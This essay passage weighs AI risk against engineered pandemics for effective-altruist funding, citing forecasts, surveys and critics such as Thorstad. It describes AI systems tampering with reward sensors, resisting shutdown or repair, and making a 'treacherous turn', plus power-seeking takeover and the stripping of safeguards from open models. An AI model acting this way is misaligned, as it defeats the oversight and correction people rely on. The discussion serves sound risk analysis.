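A hostile AI could find out where survivors are hiding and change its plan, which a virus cannot do even though it mutates. Ord also counts a permanent loss of control to AI as an existential catastrophe even if no one dies, whereas a pandemic would have to cause extinction or a permanent collapse to qualify.

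The contrast is less sharp if the people behind an engineered pandemic are still active. They could release several pathogens, or attack refuges that the first one missed. The two dangers also overlap, since an AI might use a pathogen against humanity, and people might use AI to design one. Counting such cases as AI catastrophes rather than biological ones can change which risk looks larger.

The comparison with an adversary assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking: under certain assumptions, advanced systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. The version in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* runs as follows:

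1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and to disempower humanity.
3. They could succeed, which would be an existential catastrophe.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards despite knowing the risks.
5. Work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

In his 2016 case for prioritizing AI, Holden Karnofsky gave an example of how a system could come to resist its makers. He pointed out that a sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning system could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and would then have a reason to avoid being switched off or repaired. It might discover this strategy only after its makers had tested and deployed it.

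### What Karnofsky compared AI with

Karnofsky also compared AI with other developments that might transform the world within about 20 years, including very cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing, the ability to redesign the human body or brain, and global catastrophes such as pandemics and extreme climate change. AI stood out to him because the field was advancing quickly, a few more breakthroughs might be enough, and nobody could name a clear obstacle. In the life sciences, by contrast, he could often identify slow steps in advance, such as long experiments and regulatory approval.

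He thought pandemics were more likely than transformative AI within that period, so he preferred AI because of the stakes. He could think of nothing else that was as likely to be as transformative and had such a large gap between its best and worst outcomes. Preventing a pandemic keeps the world roughly as it was, whereas a good outcome from AI could make it far better. Unexpected progress in AI could also speed up almost everything else on his list.

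In the same essays, Karnofsky acknowledged weaknesses in his case. He did not expect his forecast for AI to convince outsiders, who had not heard the conversations behind it. He also doubted that a globally catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, though he said he could imagine changing his mind within a year. A reader could accept all this and still reasonably prefer to prevent pandemics, which were more likely and had better-understood dangers.

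### Neglectedness

In the mid-2010s, AI safety was the more neglected field, since the American government alone spent billions of dollars a year on biosecurity. But 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that a relatively small share of health security spending goes to projects that reduce the risk of biological catastrophe. When Ord's book came out, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

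AI safety spending is similarly hard to define, since companies spend enormous sums on AI and only some of the work makes it safer. A fair comparison would count only spending on work in each field that reduces the chance of the worst outcomes, and deciding which spending qualifies requires judgement.

A problem also becomes less neglected as it receives more money. If doubling the spending on either problem removes the same fraction of its risk, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI is three times as large, but in 2025 Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity. If it were the only funder in either field, an extra dollar for biosecurity would do 1.8 times as much good as one for AI safety (5.4 ÷ 3).

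The calculation does not include all the money spent, and its result depends on how much government spending also guards against the worst pandemics. If governments spend several times as much on this protection as on comparable AI safety work, AI could rank above biosecurity again. Still, the calculation shows how a smaller risk can deserve priority if it is more neglected, as Ord argued in 2018.

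### Tractability

Karnofsky's biggest reservation about AI had been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work could easily be futile. His forecast that it might come much sooner helped change his mind, as did a list of problems that researchers could already study, such as stopping a system from seizing control of its own reward. Even if the early research proved useless, it would train people who could help later.

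Biosecurity has the advantage of proven remedies. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, cites evidence that simple measures such as distancing may have cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Vaccines then helped end a global pandemic for the first time in history. There is no comparable success in controlling a superintelligent AI, because no such system has existed.

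This is a strong objection to prioritizing AI on grounds of tractability, although biosecurity's remedies have mostly been used against natural diseases rather than pathogens designed to defeat them. The case for AI has to rely more on the size of the danger to make up for greater doubt about whether it can be reduced. Some people also argue that advanced AI will overtake any biosecurity project that needs decades to produce results.

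### Thorstad's case that both risks are inflated

Before moving to Vanderbilt, Thorstad spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has ties to effective altruism. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) found no argument in Ord's chapter on pandemics that would support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Palaeontologists have confirmed only one mammal extinction from disease, that of a rat on Christmas Island. In 2014 the American government commissioned a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, in which the largest modelled death toll was 80 million.

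Much of the disagreement concerns biological weapons. Ord described a Soviet programme that employed 9,000 scientists and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. Thorstad called this selective and quoted a weapons expert who concluded that the programme never produced anything that would change the outcome of a war or even a battle. Ord also cited Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents, as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad denied that this was its aim and added that a group with that aim would still need the means.

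In the comments, one reader objected that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the absence of a past catastrophe as proof of safety, but it doesn't support an estimate of 1 in 30 over, say, 1 in 3,000.

Secrecy makes the dispute harder to resolve. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said that when he pressed effective altruists for a detailed argument, they called it an information hazard. He asked a senior effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. Biosecurity specialists may have better reasons than they can publish. If so, an outsider who compares only the published arguments will underrate pandemics relative to AI.

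Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turned to AI. Many arguments for AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so that AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad distinguishes three versions of this claim:

- Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of agent would actually pursue power.
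- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the strongest version supports a forecast of catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks defenders of the idea have mostly argued for the weakest one. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

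Defenders reply that training may fail to give an AI such scruples. In one experiment, a simple agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that errors like this will happen but doubts that they will grow into indifference to human survival. He points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without giving us reason to expect a disaster.

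Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence looking for a cure for cancer and to say whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an atrocity when someone described one, but it is weak evidence of how a system would act during a long task when nobody asks about ethics. GPT-4o was also already an old model when Thorstad's paper appeared. Observing how AI agents behave while carrying out tasks would be a better test.

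Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that AI agents will tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is that across a wide range of possible rewards, in a certain sense most agents do better by keeping their options open. Being switched off closes nearly every option, so these agents would have a reason to resist it. Thorstad argues that this falls well short of showing that they would disempower humanity.

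Other philosophers take positions in between. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that there is some truth in the claim that they will, but that it may be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying its competitors.

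These objections weaken the argument that catastrophe is the default outcome. They weaken Ord's estimate less, since he thought humanity had an 80% chance of staying in control even after creating a superior intelligence. Someone can defend a 20% estimate without proving that most AI agents would seize power, but they still need a reason to choose 20% rather than 2%. Thorstad would say that nobody has provided one.

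### Where the evidence runs out

Thorstad has a broader complaint, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Effective altruists examined asteroids, volcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, found each unlikely to cause human extinction, and then placed most of their concern where evidence is scarcest. He thinks the weak case for the more familiar threats should have made effective altruists more sceptical of the rest.

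This counts against AI more than against pandemics, because people can test claims about disease against history. A researcher might begin by giving each danger a 5% chance of ending civilisation. Studying past epidemics might then lower the figure for pandemics to 1%, while the figure for AI stays at 5% because there is nothing comparable to study. AI would then rank first, although the researcher had learned nothing about it.

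Pierson and Gibert suggested that this might be the right result, since any remaining risk should lie where people cannot rule it out. Thorstad agreed that if there is a substantial existential risk in the near future, it must come from exotic sources. But he doubts that the risk is substantial, and said he would put the total a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6. If Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics both fell a hundredfold, AI would still be three times as large a risk.

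The case for acting would change, however. Thorstad credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19. He thinks preventing them is worthwhile even if extinction is very unlikely, though perhaps not as valuable as preventing malaria. His worries about AI are mainly about autonomous weapons, fraud and fake images, which he believes talk of extinction has made harder to regulate. Respirators bought for the worst pandemic would also protect people in a milder one. Much AI safety research might also help with lesser harms, but work aimed only at controlling a superintelligence would lose most of its value if none were coming.

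A separate problem is how much anyone gains by reducing an existential risk. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that humanity will still face. If the total risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century alone would raise the average only to six.

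A project is worth far more if it lowers the risk in every later century as well as this one. Supporters of AI safety can claim that their work does this by extending Bostrom's argument that a safe superintelligence would solve other problems too. Extending the argument this way is highly speculative, and Thorstad rejects the idea that risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through the present period.

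### Did the conclusion come first?

If people chose AI for social reasons and looked for arguments afterwards, we might expect the arguments to change while the priority stayed the same. Two writers sympathetic to AI safety noticed something like this in 2019. One was Tom Adamczewski, who did the work for *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper begins with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the danger came from a misaligned AI whose abilities improved in a sudden jump.

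Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in AI capability to explain how a single system could overpower everyone else and why people could not correct its goals by trial and error. The jump also made a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. If AI improved gradually, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

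By 2019, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were arguing that gradual progress could also end badly, as misaligned systems took over more of the economy and human values lost their influence. Others feared that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential. He could not always tell which argument motivated people.

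Richard Ngo reached a similar view after a conference on AI that year. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six arguments and wrote that someone could believe any one of them without the others. They differ in how well they explain a preference for AI over biosecurity:

| Argument | Reason for concern | Does it also apply to biotechnology? |
|---|---|---|
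| Maximisers | A superintelligence pursues a goal that leaves out most of what people value | No |
| Target loading | Nobody knows how to make an AI adopt the goal its designers intend | No |
| Prosaic alignment | Competition gives economic power to AIs whose values differ from ours | No |
| Human safety | No person or institution can be trusted with great power for thousands of years | Only if biotechnology gives someone that much power |
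| Misuse and vulnerabilities | People use AI to build weapons, repress others or run unsafe projects | Largely |
| Large impacts | A change as great as the industrial revolution deserves attention | Possibly |

Ngo thought that having so many arguments was weak evidence against their quality. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, this is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", or reasoning towards an answer one already wants. He also gave a good reply, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared that governments would use it deliberately, that it would go off by accident, that it would start a much larger chain reaction than expected, or that it would destabilise politics. Early campaigners might have disagreed about all of these and still been right to worry.

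A participant in the early debates said that the reasons had changed less than Ngo suggested. Yudkowsky and others had written about flawed human values from the start, and some had feared competition between many AIs, but these ideas received less attention than the runaway maximiser. Another commenter thought that progress in AI explained the shift. Researchers had once assumed that building something dangerous would require an AI that could improve itself, but the success of narrower systems suggested that they might build it directly.

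Arguments about a technology should improve as it takes shape, and the case for biosecurity has changed too, from state weapons programmes to mail-order DNA and mirror life. A change in a field's reasons is therefore only weak evidence that the field is wrong. If, for example, the reasons would change in 70% of cases where a field is right about a new danger and 90% of cases where it is wrong, seeing them change would lower the probability that the field is right from 50% to about 44%.

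Ngo's own opinion of the original arguments also fell only slightly, from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". He later decided that the first three arguments and a stronger version of the last were parts of a single argument, which is that humans control the world because they are the most intelligent species and may lose that control if they become the second most intelligent. Ord gave the same reason for his estimate. Ben Garfinkel supports work on AI safety, but he told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that the case needed closer analysis before anyone urged people to switch careers.

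A better test is whether confidence fell when an important premise lost support. Adamczewski's account implies that it should have, at least for a while, because the premise of a sudden jump in AI capabilities had made catastrophe look likely and the arguments that replaced it were less developed. Yet AI's average rating in the EA Survey rose throughout these years. The rise fits the critics' suspicion, but AI was also advancing quickly, which made powerful systems seem closer and could have outweighed the loss of one premise.

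The newer arguments also differ in how well they support ranking AI above biosecurity. One reader of Adamczewski's work asked why misuse, war and repression were specific to AI rather than true of any important technology. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus has equally good reasons to restrict the information AI models provide and to buy respirators. Only the danger that AI systems will act against human wishes has no counterpart in biology, so the claim that AI deserves higher priority depends mostly on that danger.

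## Whether outsiders and events bear the ranking out

Ord and most of those who defend his ranking belong to effective altruism, so independent judgements from outsiders would be valuable evidence. Events can also help by showing whose earlier predictions came true.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of outside judgements comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had done unusually well in earlier contests, mostly by predicting short-term political and economic events. The institute found the experts partly by approaching organisations that work on existential risk.

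This method brought in many effective altruists. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an EA meetup, according to a passage of the full report quoted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Going to one meetup doesn't make someone a member, but the experts as a group were clearly not outsiders, as most of the superforecasters were.

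Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest.

The organisers worried about information hazards, so they asked about biological catastrophes only in surveys before and after the tournament, and collected no written reasons. The AI forecasts, by contrast, followed months of argument. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey.

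The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. AI experts judged AI, and biorisk experts judged pathogens.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen kills that many | 0.8% | 3% |
| A natural pathogen kills that many | 1% | 0.85% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
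| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

AI ranks above engineered pathogens for mass death as well as for extinction. Among the superforecasters, however, the gap depends heavily on the outcome. They thought AI 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, but less than three times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The second gap narrows further if natural diseases are included, which brings the total for pathogens to 1.8%. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing that many people, higher than AI's.

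The order doesn't seem to result from comparing experts' figures from two different professions, whose members may worry most about the danger they study. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group in the tournament, including experts from other fields, thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

Pandemics matter more if smaller disasters count. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people today) within five years, and a 3.63% chance that a natural one would. The biorisk experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%.

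These differences affect where an extra dollar would do the most good. Suppose again that Coefficient Giving is the only funder, and that doubling the spending on either problem removes the same fraction of its risk. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, an extra dollar for AI safety would do about seven times as much good as one for biosecurity. On their figures for mass death from AI and engineered pathogens, a dollar for biosecurity would do twice as much good as one for AI safety. On the experts' figures, the biosecurity dollar would do more good for both outcomes, but less than twice as much.

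The participants favoured AI when asked to divide resources. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes three hypothetical budgets: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share in every case, except that superforecasters in the final survey gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. They made these choices in 2022, when AI safety received much less money than it does now, so their answers don't show how they would divide an extra $10,000 today.

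The superforecasters knew Ord's estimates, because the organisers had included his 10% for AI in the background material. But Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics about 33 times as high as that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. They were evidently willing to depart from his ranking, which makes their agreement with him about AI and pandemics more informative.

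### How much weight the tournament can bear

Some participants were unimpressed by the forecasting. One recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Another said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including that AI might kill everyone.

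The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. When the institute surveyed members of the public, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and about one in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Specialists and experienced forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has measured by how much. The organisers had also shown these two groups earlier estimates of AI risk, several of which were exactly 5%.

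Such problems should affect the size of the estimates more than their order. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war, so much of the disagreement may reflect how pessimistic people are in general. People whose estimates of extinction risk differ a hundredfold can still agree about which danger is larger.

The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile, however. They gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other attackers. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, expected slightly more attacks of this size. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes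 to disaster, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. The experts remained much more worried, above all about AI. The persistent disagreement makes it hard to tell which group had the better arguments, but the dates for some of the shorter-term forecasts have since passed.

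When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

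The experts may deserve less credit than this suggests, since they were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. People who assume that technology advances quickly will do well on questions about AI when AI advances quickly. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

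The more accurate forecasters also didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, as the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI suggest that they expected it to advance too slowly, but the tournament's results so far don't show whether they underestimated its dangers.

### Warnings from AI researchers

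AI researchers know more about AI than the superforecasters do, and most have no connection with effective altruism, though the people who survey them often have one. Katja Grace, who argued that gradual progress could also end badly, led one of the first large surveys, which 352 researchers answered. It asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the forecasts had been "just right" overall.

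Grace's group, AI Impacts, later surveyed many more researchers, with 2,778 responding in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was about 5%. The organisers chose researchers who had published at leading conferences, not those interested in AI risk. But only 17% of those invited had answered the previous survey, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. The figure suggests that concern had spread well beyond the movement, but it is not an exact measure of the profession's opinion.

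In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, organised it. Some signatories ran AI companies, but others, such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had built their careers long before effective altruism existed. Their support undermines the idea that only a small circle of friends took the danger seriously. But the statement does not rank AI against pandemics, so it is not evidence for putting AI first.

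The warnings have since grown more urgent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. How much the survey adds to earlier ones depends on whom the organisers asked. A researcher can also want to slow AI because of its effects on jobs or politics, without thinking it more likely than a pandemic to end civilisation.

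Other recent warnings come from people close to the movement. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Christiano is an accomplished researcher with long experience of the problem, but he is also Karnofsky's former housemate and advised Open Philanthropy when Karnofsky was building its AI programme, so his opinion is hardly independent confirmation of the movement's.

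None of these researchers was asked to compare AI with engineered pathogens, and most would have no special knowledge of pathogens. A virologist's warning about laboratories would be just as incomplete as evidence about the ranking. The tournament included few biorisk experts, but it remains better evidence about the ranking than the surveys and statements.

### Matthews changes his mind

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews suspected that computer science majors had talked each other into AI safety. In 2026, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He recalled worrying that a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. At the conference he had met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who now shapes Claude's character, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety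 group Redwood Research. He thought devoting a career to AI was a bad bet, and now thinks the bet succeeded far more than he could have imagined.

Matthews had reasoned that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, and banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He later concluded that these institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. He also admitted to a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. His first mistake resembles one Karnofsky admitted in 2016, when he found that the experts who had stayed silent did not have an unstated rebuttal.

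He now works for Coefficient Giving. His colleagues there may have influenced his new view, but AI had also advanced a great deal between the two articles. Either way, his change of mind is weaker evidence than it would be if he had stayed outside the community.

His retraction is also narrower than it first appears. He regrets dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He wrote that his error was not a failure to adopt these people's exact views about AI's dangers, on which they disagreed then and still do. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet begun to work on AI safety full-time. He did not compare AI with pandemics.

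Some readers accepted the retraction but disputed what followed from it. One long-standing sceptic agreed that the community had been right about the course of AI but doubted that its safety work had achieved much. He argued that companies would have tried to understand and control their models anyway, because they want reliable products. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had also spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier. On this view, the movement might have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and chicken welfare.

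Others answered that effective altruists had helped to staff government AI safety institutes and independent testing organisations, often for lower pay. Another commenter, who did not take sides, replied that these were only intermediate steps, and that the sceptic doubted whether such steps did any good. One commenter thought a stronger criticism was that early safety advocates had helped to start and speed up the race between AI companies.

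The exchange touched on pandemics only in passing. A commenter argued that a threat to humanity does not by itself justify redirecting a movement's efforts, since otherwise effective altruists should have been working on pandemics, nuclear disarmament and asteroids from the start. So even if the community foresaw the rise of AI, it might have been wrong to put so much effort there, because the value of that effort depends on what it can change.

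Matthews now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more." One reader proposed extending the same trust to researchers who think AI systems might be conscious. This shows how easily a good record on one question can give someone authority on another. A person may predict test scores and revenue very well without any special insight into consciousness or viruses.

### Who predicted the pace of AI

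Matthews's argument relies on a track record, and in October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared several track records in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he was checking his own article, published by 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded. But he reported his misses along with his successes.

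In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In another survey, which more than 1,000 AI researchers answered in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

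Some forecasts were much closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median participant in another survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for 2025, and the actual result was 40.7%. But the same people underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 percentage points.

Members of the AI safety community have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, described AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, on the measures they could quantify. They later revised this to about 75%. Todd, who counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, put it at 70 to 90%.

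The community's record of forecasting the speed of AI progress is therefore good but uneven, and it looks better for the past few years than for the years when Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI by 2010. This record also weakens the sociological explanation that these beliefs came only from fascination with computers or a wish to please colleagues. If they had, the community's forecasts should have overestimated progress far more often. Instead, AI mostly advanced faster than even people surrounded by AI enthusiasts expected.

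### From progress to danger

Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve may still be wrong about whether it will turn against people. For example, faster progress does not change Ord's estimate of a 20% chance that people lose control of AI. A forecaster who expected slow progress could still have been right that people would keep powerful systems in check.

A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the speed of AI progress matters. The superforecasters who answered it put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they raised this to 1%, and the experts went from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters now accept that such systems will arrive well before 2070, their estimate should rise at least fourfold, and AI's lead over pathogens should grow unless the same systems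 also make pathogens more dangerous. Their estimate would still be far below Ord's 10%, although his figure also covers a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

Timing accounts for part of the remaining disagreement about danger. After the tournament, the institute brought together sceptics and people more concerned about AI to examine why they disagreed. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI differed by about 20 percentage points. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader range of harms, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant 40%. The sceptics also saw danger in advanced AI, but expected the harm to come later or to be less final.

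No similar record exists for the ranking of AI over biosecurity. To test it, a forecaster would have to compare the two dangers and then wait for a catastrophe, which effective altruists hope to prevent. COVID-19 confirmed that they were right to warn about pandemics, but it killed far less than 1% of humanity and is limited evidence about a pathogen designed to kill. AI's successes in mathematics are equally limited evidence that an AI would seize power. They show how capable AI has become, and a capable system can do more harm if it or its owner has bad aims.

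### When AI makes pandemics more likely

The risks from AI and biology are still harder to compare where they overlap. A language model could help someone with little training obtain or modify a pathogen, and specialised AI tools could help an expert design one, even if none of these systems had goals of its own.

Early tests found that language models gave little help in preparing biological attacks. In January 2024 RAND, an American policy institute, found that attack plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more or less workable than plans from teams with only the internet. OpenAI reported the same month that, in a test of 100 biology experts and students, access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage on tasks related to making a biological threat.

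The models improved quickly. In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a test of how well people and AI systems solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, which also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. But novices could not previously turn to a textbook for this kind of advice on why an experiment has failed.

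The Forecasting Research Institute then asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity what such abilities would mean. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and thought it would rise to 1.5% if a model could match a team of top virologists on the test. Most had expected no model to do this until after 2030, but o3 apparently already had. They thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. These specialists mostly came from the profession best placed to judge the risk, but SecureBio and the institute both have ties to effective altruist funders.

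When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon, so it added filters that block dangerous biological answers and tightened protection against theft of the model. OpenAI adopted similar precautions for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Filters cost money to run and annoy legitimate researchers, which suggests that the companies took the risk seriously, though critics could suspect them of exaggerating their products' powers.

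Whether this supports putting AI first depends partly on how catastrophes that AI causes through bioweapons are counted. Forecasters in the tournament named bioweapons as one way AI could cause extinction, so some of the AI risk in their figures is also biological, though nobody asked them how much. Assuming the figures for pathogens include none of these cases, if about a third of the AI catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity involved an engineered pathogen, counting them as biological instead would make the two dangers equal, on both the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. On the same assumption, the share for extinction would have to be about a third on the experts' figures and nearly half on the superforecasters'.

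A funder cares less about the label than about what would prevent the deaths. Filters on a model stop some attackers early, and one company can protect millions of people by getting its filters right. But those filters don't protect against a rival's model that lacks them, and users can often strip safeguards from a model they can download. Respirators and wastewater monitoring work no matter how an attacker learned to make the virus. If AI is making engineered pandemics several times more likely, as the specialists believed, that is a reason to spend more on these defences, even for people who take up biosecurity only because they worry about AI.

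Some of the money may already be moving that way. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) mentions a philanthropic project, partly funded by Anthropic and OpenAI, to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The project targets ordinary disease, but anything that stopped colds from spreading through the air might also slow an engineered virus.

Evidence that AI helps terrorists make viruses strengthens the case for biosecurity at least as much as the case for AI safety. Biosecurity defences would help less against a hostile AI, which could switch to another weapon if a pathogen failed. Research that prevented an AI from becoming hostile would protect against all of its weapons.
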